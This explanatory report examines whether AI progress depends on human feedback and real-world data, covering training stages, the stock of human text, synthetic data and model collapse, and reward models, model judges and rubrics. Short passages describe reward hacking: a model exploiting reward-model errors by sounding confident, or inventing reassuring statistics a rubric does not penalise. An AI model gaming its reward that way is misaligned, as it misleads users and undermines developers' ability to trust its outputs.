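# Does AI Progress Need Human Feedback and Real-World Data?

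## What an AI system learns from, and what "necessary" could mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) and a procedure that turns one piece of text into another. Its abilities come from training rather than being written in by hand. During training, a computer compares the model's output with some standard and adjusts the parameters so that the next output fits the standard a little better. The source of that standard matters a great deal. An **outside signal** is information used in training that the model being trained did not produce, such as a web page, an exam question, a customer's complaint or a laboratory result. **Self-generated data** is text, problems, answers or marks that a model produces and its developers then train it on.

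Outside signals cost money, and some are finite, so many researchers would like to need fewer of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 74% date from 2026, though the search favoured recent work. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can keep getting better while people supply less and less of what the systems learn from. Part of the disagreement is about what "need" means.

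### The stages of training

Training starts with text prediction. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that really followed more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the developers have a **base model**, which has been trained only on text prediction and not yet on tasks or preferences. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this process unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because they released the training data along with the models. They trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic PDFs, and then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, maths and general knowledge. Developers call this extra round mid-training. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, describes it as a bridge to the later stages, because the method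 is still text prediction but the material is more specialised. Most of the text is **stored human input**, meaning writing, code and other artefacts that people made earlier for their own reasons and that training reuses.

A base model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue.

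The remedy is **supervised fine-tuning**, which continues next-token prediction but only on examples of requests with good answers. Olmo 3's reasoning model was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples. Some of the requests came from ordinary users, including roughly 80,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The answers came from other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Models can easily write many answers to the same problem. A third of the examples are maths problems from a single public collection, with about sixteen answers to each problem, so some 753,000 examples come from roughly 47,000 problems.

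The next stage is training on preferences. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model trains against those predictions. Ettinger and colleagues used no human comparisons at this stage for their reasoning model, Olmo 3. They had a strong model and a much weaker one each answer 200,000 prompts, then trained Olmo 3 to favour the strong model's answers. Training it to imitate those answers directly had made it worse, so the contrast with a bad answer provided information that the good answer alone did not.

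The last stage is **reinforcement learning** (RL), in which a model tries something, receives a score called the **reward**, and is adjusted towards what scored well. The **verifier** is whatever decides whether an answer is right: a test suite, a proof checker, a rubric, a person or another model. (Chen and colleagues keep the word for checkers with a guarantee of soundness and call the rest judges. This report uses the broad sense because it asks who or what does the checking.) For longer tasks, developers build an **RL environment**, a simulated workplace or program with tasks and a verifier, in which the model practises. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, likens these environments to video games. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with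 a program as the checker teaches judgement.

RL of this last kind is called RL with verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, says it became a major training stage in 2025, and Raschka found it was used mainly for maths and code at that point. DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, took 147,000 GPU-hours of RL, compared with 2.8 million for its base model. Lambert puts the RL share at about 5% of the total and reports that RL has since taken up an increasing share of the computing behind leading models. How much this growth matters depends on whether RL adds ability or only draws out what the model already learned from predicting text. If it only draws ability out, the stored text limits how capable the model can become. Lambert thinks that view fits models given a small amount of later training, but doubts that it fits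 the large amounts frontier developers now use.

### One coding problem, step by step

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes the start and end times of a day's meetings and returns the smallest number of rooms needed. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A computer runs each attempt against a set of tests and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. If three attempts pass, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

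Olmo 3's training method builds on a technique called group relative policy optimization, which judges each attempt against the others in its group. In the simplest form,

*advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group*

so each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375. The update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. Had all eight passed, or all eight failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. A problem teaches only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes does not, which means that a fixed stock of problems wears out as the model improves.

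| Part of the step | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| Text behind the base model | Programmers, scientists and other writers, mostly years earlier |
| The problem | A person, or a model that reworked problems people had written |
| The tests | A person, or another model |
| The eight attempts | The model in training |
| The score | A computer that ran the tests |

Another model often writes the tests. For one part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues gathered Python problems from public collections, had QwQ-32B write up to sixteen solutions to each, and kept the solutions that passed tests written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. No person wrote or marked those solutions, but they still count as outside signals for Olmo 3 because it produced none of them. The human contribution came earlier, in the text that QwQ-32B and GPT-4.1 had learned from.

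The tests also contain human decisions. For example, whoever wrote them decided, perhaps without noticing, whether a meeting that ends at ten conflicts with one that starts at ten. The model will learn that decision as if it were a fact.

The example involves four kinds of input that arguments about AI progress often confuse. *Text* is material to imitate. *Problems* are things to attempt. *Marks* are judgments of those attempts, or standards that someone set in advance for judging them. *Outcomes in the world* are what happens when someone or something acts, such as a program crashing, a bridge holding or a patient recovering. A software test combines a mark with an outcome, because the expected output is a standard someone set and the program's actual output is an event in a machine. A developer could do without new text and still need new problems, or have an endless supply of problems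 but no reliable way to mark the answers.

### Person or world, live or stored

A **human in the loop** is a person who supplies problems, grades or decisions during training or research. A system can also get feedback from the world without a person. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, rejects a faulty line whether or not anyone is watching. A chemical assay measures how strongly a compound binds to a protein, and nobody has to prefer one compound to another. Some human feedback involves little contact with the world, as when a rater picks the more pleasant of two poems, which adds a judgement but no experiment. When a model scores its own answers by how confident it is in them, neither a person nor the outside world is in the loop.

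However, a compiler enforces rules that people wrote and runs in a moment in the same data centre as the model, whereas an assay depends on chemistry that nobody specified and takes laboratory time. Evidence that a model can learn from compilers is therefore weak evidence about whether it can do without assays.

The distinction between person and world affects how to read research on "self-improvement". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as improvement without continuous human supervision, and expressly allows outside verifiers and teacher models. Chen and colleagues sort systems into three arrangements by who validates a change. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, which they call human-on-the-loop, an automatic signal does the routine checking and a person audits the results. In the third, a closed loop,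 the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the second arrangement. Successes there show that a person can stop marking each answer, but they leave open whether a system can improve with no outside check.

Human input can also be live or stored. Live input comes from people during training and is available only while they work. Stored input already exists, and developers can copy it as often as they like. Yang and colleagues describe existing collections of data as a "fixed stock", in contrast to data that a model gets by acting in an environment or generates itself. Olmo 3's developers relied heavily on stored input but also used live input. Before settling on a version of the fine-tuned model, they put a series of questions to each candidate and judged the replies by feel, which they call a "vibe-test". The distinction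 also helps explain why "zero-data" **self-play**, training in which a model or copies of it supply the opponents or problems it learns from, can still depend on human input. Such a system may use no human problems, but if it starts from a base model, it builds on an enormous quantity of stored human writing.

### Three senses of "necessary"

Someone who calls feedback a necessary driver of AI progress may mean that progress is *impossible* without it. A single counterexample would disprove that claim. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, so mastering chess does not require records of human games. But chess has exact rules, and a computer can check the result of a game automatically and without error, so this example may not carry over to medicine or management.

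A weaker claim is that progress is *slower* without human feedback or real-world data. A single success without them can't settle this claim, because testing it requires comparing how long each route takes and how much it costs. The practical difference between the two claims can be small, since someone with a five-year plan effectively needs an input that saves ten years.

The claim could instead be that progress has *no defined direction* without feedback. Chen and colleagues define improvement relative to an evaluator that determines what counts as better. People settled this for chess when they wrote the rules, but nobody has settled it for a legal brief or a research programme. Chen and colleagues add that even an excellent verifier only ranks answers to a question somebody has already chosen, and cannot detect when that question is no longer worth asking. A system could therefore improve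 quickly and measurably at something no one wants. Experiments on learning speed cannot refute this claim, because it is about what a system should get better at.

One view in the debate is that people and markets are irreplaceable, because only people who use, buy and reject what AI produces can show whether it is any good, and because much of the skill that AI would need has never been written down. Reed (2026) takes this view in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating research and development is not enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in all areas.

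Others hold that AI systems need experience but not human data. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both prominent reinforcement learning researchers, expect these systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions in the world rather than from human teachers.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects self-generated data to be mostly enough. Transformer reports that he thinks automated researchers would soon find methods with far better **sample efficiency** (how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill). They would then use a small amount of human or real-world data, largely to confirm that the methods work.

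Transformer concludes that the two camps in its article disagree far more about when superintelligence will arrive than about whether it will. One camp expects it within months of AI taking over its own research, while the other thinks it might take five or twenty years. That places most of the disagreement between Reed and Davidson under "slower", and Reed did tell Transformer that the need for data would slow things down. But his essay claims that automated research is not sufficient, which means something else has to be added before superintelligence can arrive at all. Evidence of delay does not establish this stronger claim.

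## Human text and what happens when models train on their own output

Human text is the largest outside signal in a language model's training. Whether a shortage would hold AI back depends on how much past improvement came from text rather than better ways of building models, and on whether models can write the missing text themselves.

### Better text or better models

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers tried to separate the two contributions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe (that year's network design and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger selection from scrapes of the whole web. The researchers trained small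 models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing). They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by prediction error, which depends on the text being predicted.

They expressed the gains as compute efficiency, meaning how many times less computing a newer recipe or collection needs to reach the score of an older one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a gain of 12.0 times and better models 3.7 times. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 recipe and text together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, compared with the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would suggest. The separate figures can therefore be used to rank the two contributions, but not to calculate the total gain.

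The small scale of the run is a serious limit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) puts GPT-4's training at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five million times as much as the small run. Poor text harms a small model because it has little capacity, whereas a large one may absorb such text without much harm. Much research on models also aims to stop very large training runs from breaking down, and a small run can't measure that benefit. The choice of benchmarks mattered too. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks' easy questions in plain English hardly draw on such material.

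The experimenters tested no synthetic text, and most of their later collections were selected from the same source, a public web archive called Common Crawl. So the 12-fold gain mostly measures how well people and their filtering programs choose from existing text. Selection can't keep improving a fixed stock forever, but it does matter. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained identical models on equal amounts of web text from different collections. The average benchmark score was 8.83 with the pages that a classifier had rated least educational and 13.77 with DCLM, a carefully filtered collection.

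In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues seem to give text a much smaller role. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments and extrapolations account for a factor of 3,360, including a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They left better datasets out of the total because they considered the figure from the literature, a factor of 3 or less, too uncertain.

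Most of the conflict comes from the starting date. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so a comparison that begins in 2019 leaves out the largest step that Gundlach and colleagues found. They also ran no experiments on datasets, and they extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They cite the September experiment as a sign that newer text collections could matter more. They attribute another gain, of 3.7 times (the match with the figure above is a coincidence), to developers learning that they had been giving large models too little text. They count this as progress in algorithms, but it increased the demand for data.

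### How much human text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of text by counting web pages. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on. But a model gains something from reading the same text several times, which they count as multiplying the stock by up to five. These corrections roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

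The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The range moves about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. They don't expect progress to stop at that point, because they think synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training will probably make up the difference.

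The same trend would put the largest runs of 2026 at nearly 60 trillion tokens. Openly documented runs are smaller. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models trained from scratch, gives just over 30 trillion. Developers of the leading closed models often don't publish these figures, so this is weak evidence that growth has slowed. But the Laguna developers had already run short of good text. They had about 27 trillion unique tokens, and their first mixture repeated the most valuable ones too often, so they loosened their filters on web pages and had models rephrase text on a large scale. Scarcity can therefore affect which data developers train on years before the whole stock runs out.

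Villalobos and colleagues estimate that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, but much of this is in private messages and on closed platforms. They estimate that the searchable web grows by 0% to 10% a year, far more slowly than training sets. Using all the non-public text would violate its writers' privacy and postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write wouldn't solve the problem either, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

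Some public sources of human writing are producing less of it. Questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell after ChatGPT appeared, presumably because many programmers now ask a chatbot. Those questions are stored in a company's logs instead of on a page that anyone can copy. The web also contains more and more machine-written text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. Few of those words end up on public pages, but developers who scrape the web can no longer assume that a person wrote what they find.

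### Model collapse

**Model collapse** is the loss of variety and accuracy when models are trained repeatedly on model output. A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). We draw 100 numbers from it, discard the original curve, and fit a new one to the numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable.

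The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the numbers, taken together, than the true mean does, because it was calculated from them. The squared distances therefore come out slightly too small, on average by one part in 100:

*expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance*

If we draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another curve to them, and keep repeating the process, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. No single step looks like a failure because each one reduces the expected variance by only 1%.

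Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 runs that use this correction, and the spread shrinks towards zero in all of them. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but gains and losses of equal percentage don't cancel out. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75%. The variance of a typical run therefore shrinks, in this case by about 1% a generation, while a few runs grow very wide and keep the average at 1. With plain maximum likelihood, the bias adds to these random losses, so a typical run has only about 13% of its original variance after 100 generations.

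Rare things disappear first. Suppose a text contains some word once, and a model learns only how often each word occurs, then writes a new text of the same length. There is a 37% chance that the new text omits the word, in which case no later model can learn it. For a word that occurs 1,000 times, a bound proved by Suresh and colleagues puts the chance of vanishing within 100 generations below 1 in 20,000. For the bell curve, the number of generations until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. Large datasets slow the process greatly, at least in these simple cases, where each new model fits its data almost perfectly.

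Language models don't fit their training data perfectly, so a model trained on another model's output can inherit its errors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and had it continue every passage. They then trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process. Later generations made more errors on real Wikipedia text. Their output also became more uniform, though it included some passages that the first model would almost never have written. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

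When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Their use of beam search to generate text probably also made performance worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it discards unusual phrasing before the next model trains on the text.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that each generation's data replaces the data before it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of short children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, prediction error rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data alone doesn't explain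 the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If synthetic data replace the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so the error added in generation *i* shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the datasets are equally large but contain no original data, the added error shrinks only in proportion to 1/*i*, and the total grows without limit.

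The accumulating models received no new human text and needed only to keep the old text, which is an argument against the idea that preventing collapse requires a steady supply of new writing. The evidence has weak points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment. In models that generate images of faces, errors still rose slowly as the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

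Avoiding collapse is also a low standard, since it means only that the error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports their fraction as 0.1%, while *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports it as 1%. Kang and colleagues say the 1% result comes from a test on a small model, and they doubt that it carries over to realistic training.

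Developers have meanwhile gone far beyond either percentage.

### How developers use synthetic text

Microsoft's Phi models were early examples. Their developers had language models write textbook-style text, on the theory that a model learns more from a dense explanation than from an average web page. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4, a later model in the series, found such text especially useful for reasoning but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

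Rephrasing is now at least as important. A developer gives a language model a web page with an instruction such as "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial", then trains on the result. Using several instructions turns one page into several training documents. The facts come mostly from the human-written page and the wording from the model.

Nvidia has done this on a very large scale, starting with Nemotron-CC, a collection that included about two trillion rephrased tokens. At first Nvidia rephrased only the best web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that it then rephrased the next tier of quality, applying five instructions to pages from 110 snapshots of the web and producing another 2.1 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote these pages, so the text isn't the output of Nvidia's own model.

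Other developers reuse Nvidia's text. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train one new model come from Nvidia's collections, which mix human and synthetic text, according to *Motif 3* (2026). *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture that repeats Nvidia's synthetic text several times instead of using any of Nvidia's large pool of medium-quality human pages. Because developers share this text, if Qwen3 regularly misinterprets some kind of page, the same mistake can enter several otherwise unrelated models.

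Some recent models are trained on trillions of synthetic tokens. For the model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Most of the models were trained on 22 trillion tokens drawn from that data. Nearly 17% of the data is worked solutions to problems, which spell out reasoning that web pages often leave implicit. The developers did not verify the synthetic text and worried mainly about repetition, because generated text easily falls into a few patterns at this scale. This resembles the loss of variety in model collapse, but it can happen in a single generation.

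### How much of the mixture can be synthetic

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web, rephrased and textbook-style text in different mixtures. A model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than one trained only on web text, at least with larger amounts of data. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best proportion of rephrased text was around 30%. High proportions worked less well for larger models than for smaller ones.

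In their experiment, textbook-style text caused some of the damage that the theory of model collapse predicts, but rephrased text caused no visible decline, which contradicts part of the theory. A likely reason for the difference is that each rephrased page starts from a different human page and keeps some of its variety, while a generated textbook starts from little more than keywords or an outline. The experiment covers only one generation, so it can't rule out a slow decline over many. The speed-up would also be smaller in practice, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with *unfiltered* web text, and having a model rewrite messy pages into clear English brings some of the same improvement as a good filter.

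Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger comparison. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on twelve benchmarks. The model trained on DCLM, the best collection of human text they tested, scored 13.77. The table gives the scores for models trained on text that a small model had rewritten into four formats, first alone and then mixed half and half with good web text.

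| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing synthetic and human text helped in every format, though for maths problems the gain was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Training only on maths problems even gave better results than training on the best human collection. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the proportion of synthetic text from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%, about twice the share Kang and colleagues recommend.

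The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, most of it human, so training on a lot of machine-written text is a disadvantage. Niklaus and colleagues measured answers to test questions, and they acknowledge the problem that training on millions of questions with answers prepares a model for that format. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading comprehension test by almost 19 points, while scores on a test of everyday common sense fell below those for plain web text. The best mixture therefore depends on what the model is for.

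Both studies found that a more capable model doesn't necessarily write better training text. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, text from a model with 8 billion parameters was at least as useful as text from one with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit from using models with more than 1 billion. They also compared two small models that rewrote pages as maths problems. In an initial sample, Qwen 3 followed the instruction every time, whereas SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 documents opened with the same word, and Niklaus and colleagues think this sameness did more harm than SmolLM2's mistakes.

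The benefit of rewriting seems to come from putting what people wrote into a form that is easier to learn from. It can't come mainly from a stronger model passing on its knowledge if a small model can do the rewriting. Rewriting makes more of the existing text useful, including pages that a filter would have discarded. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a training set of high-rated web pages with rewritten versions of low-rated ones, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. But rewriting still can't add information about an event if neither the original page nor the rewriting model contained it.

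Rephrasing does not always help either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares the results of training a model further on 10 billion tokens of Nvidia's real text, its synthetic text or a mixture of the two. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439 respectively. The model's developers chose the real text, which did slightly better on knowledge and maths.

SYNTH, a wholly synthetic collection built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, is the boldest attempt to do without web text. Its makers report in *It's All Training* (2026) that a 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH can follow instructions and reason without further training, while the same model trained on web text gives no valid answers at that stage. Niklaus and colleagues had tested a 2025 edition of SYNTH, which scored 10.03, far below DCLM's 13.77, though their benchmarks may not measure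 what SYNTH is designed to teach.

SYNTH still depends on stored human input, but it suggests that a small, well-chosen set of human text can support a usable model when another model elaborates on it. The resulting model has narrower knowledge, however. When asked about people and things outside the 50,000 articles, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on the web. Its makers count this as a strength, since a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information invents fewer facts, but supplying the missing knowledge would still require another source.

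## Who marks the answers: people, other models and automatic checks

Learning to predict text doesn't teach a model which of its own answers are good, so someone or something has to mark them. OpenAI hired contractors to rank answers by hand when it trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Other models and computer programs now do much of the marking, and a program can mark millions of answers without human supervision. People still influence the marks, partly through the instructions, reference answers and tests that these models and programs use.

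### Human preference

Poems, emails and summaries have no correct version to check against. People tend to be inconsistent when they mark such things out of ten, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Preference learning turns these choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

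*chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B*

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

The scores come from the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of the next token. Training adjusts it until the formula fits the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the chance the formula gave the person's choice. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B.

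Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human marks, because the reward model marked the answers.

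A modest amount of human work had a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly didn't contain more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at doing what people asked. Training on preferences also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the drop by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

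Human marks are noisy, and the contractors agreed with one another just 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others', the models predicted the second group's choices 69.6% of the time. A reward model could therefore substitute for an individual contractor fairly well. But it had learned from a few dozen people working under OpenAI's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues say their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group rather than to human values in general.

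A reward model is also only an approximation, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit its errors. If the reward model slightly overrates confident answers, the language model can earn more reward by sounding confident, whether or not it is right. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called **reward hacking**. Ouyang and colleagues limited the problem by penalising the language model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version. Another remedy is to retrain the reward model with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, which people must provide each time.

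Yang and colleagues argue that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability. Even a patient contractor may be unable to follow either of two proofs. They can still state a preference, but it will probably reflect how the proofs are written rather than whether they are correct.

### Other models as markers

A language model can make the comparisons instead. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, with showing that models can evaluate answers against written principles. The judging model reads a request, two possible answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Its choices can then train a reward model, as contractors' choices do.

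*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, shows how much care it takes to use a model as a judge. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 first wrote its own answer to the request, then compared the two candidates with it. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times and randomly assigned the answers to first or second place, since a judging model may favour one position. It averaged the four results and dropped pairs that were too close. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score answers higher just for being long. This left 66,000 pairs.

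No contractor ranked those pairs. The only new human input was a page of instructions for the judge, but that page contains many human decisions. Under it, the judge should favor concise answers, creative ones where a request calls for creativity, and clarifying questions over guesses when a request is ambiguous. A different author might have decided that users find such questions annoying, and the reward model would have learned that instead. The rest of the human input already existed. The requests came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share their data, and DeepSeek-V3 had learned what people mean by words like "helpful" from an enormous amount of human writing.

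General principles are too vague for many professional tasks. A **rubric** is a more specific list, written by an expert, of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A model checks the answer against each item, and a program adds up the points. Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for replies to a message from someone with chest pain. A reply earns 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking what medicines they take, and loses 4 for recommending a dose of any medicine. A reply that mentions the ambulance and recommends a dose, but doesn't ask about medicines, scores 1 out of 8, or 0.125. That score can serve as a reward.

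The doctor writes the rubric once, and the grading model can apply it to thousands of attempts. The human work grows with the number of questions instead of the number of answers, which is one reason developers pay for expert-written tasks. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. An answer that invents a reassuring statistic loses no points if no item penalizes invented facts, and a model trained against the rubric for long enough may learn to invent such statistics.

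A model marking answers will also approve a false claim if it has learned the same one, and this weakness matters most when a model marks its own answers. Tayal and colleagues report that a model's attempts at self-correction get worse when the critic shares its blind spots. A separately trained critic helps, and so does evidence from outside the models, such as the result of running some code, but that evidence exists only for tasks with something reliable to check.

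### Automatic checks and the update they drive

In mathematics and programming, a program can check answers by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, or by running code against a set of tests. These checks cover only part of each subject. DeepSeek left proofs out of its maths training because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, and instead used problems whose answer is a number, expression or equation. A proof checker can verify proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians write most of theirs in ordinary prose.

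DeepSeek used the group-relative method from the meeting-room example. The version in *DeepSeek-R1* also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

*advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation*

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, each earning a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25. The squared distance from the average is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure, which averages 0.1875 over the eight attempts, and the square root of that is 0.433. Each pass therefore gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight:

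| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Two measures keep each update from changing the model too much. Once an attempt's probability has changed by more than a set factor, changing it further in the same direction brings no more benefit. The method also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

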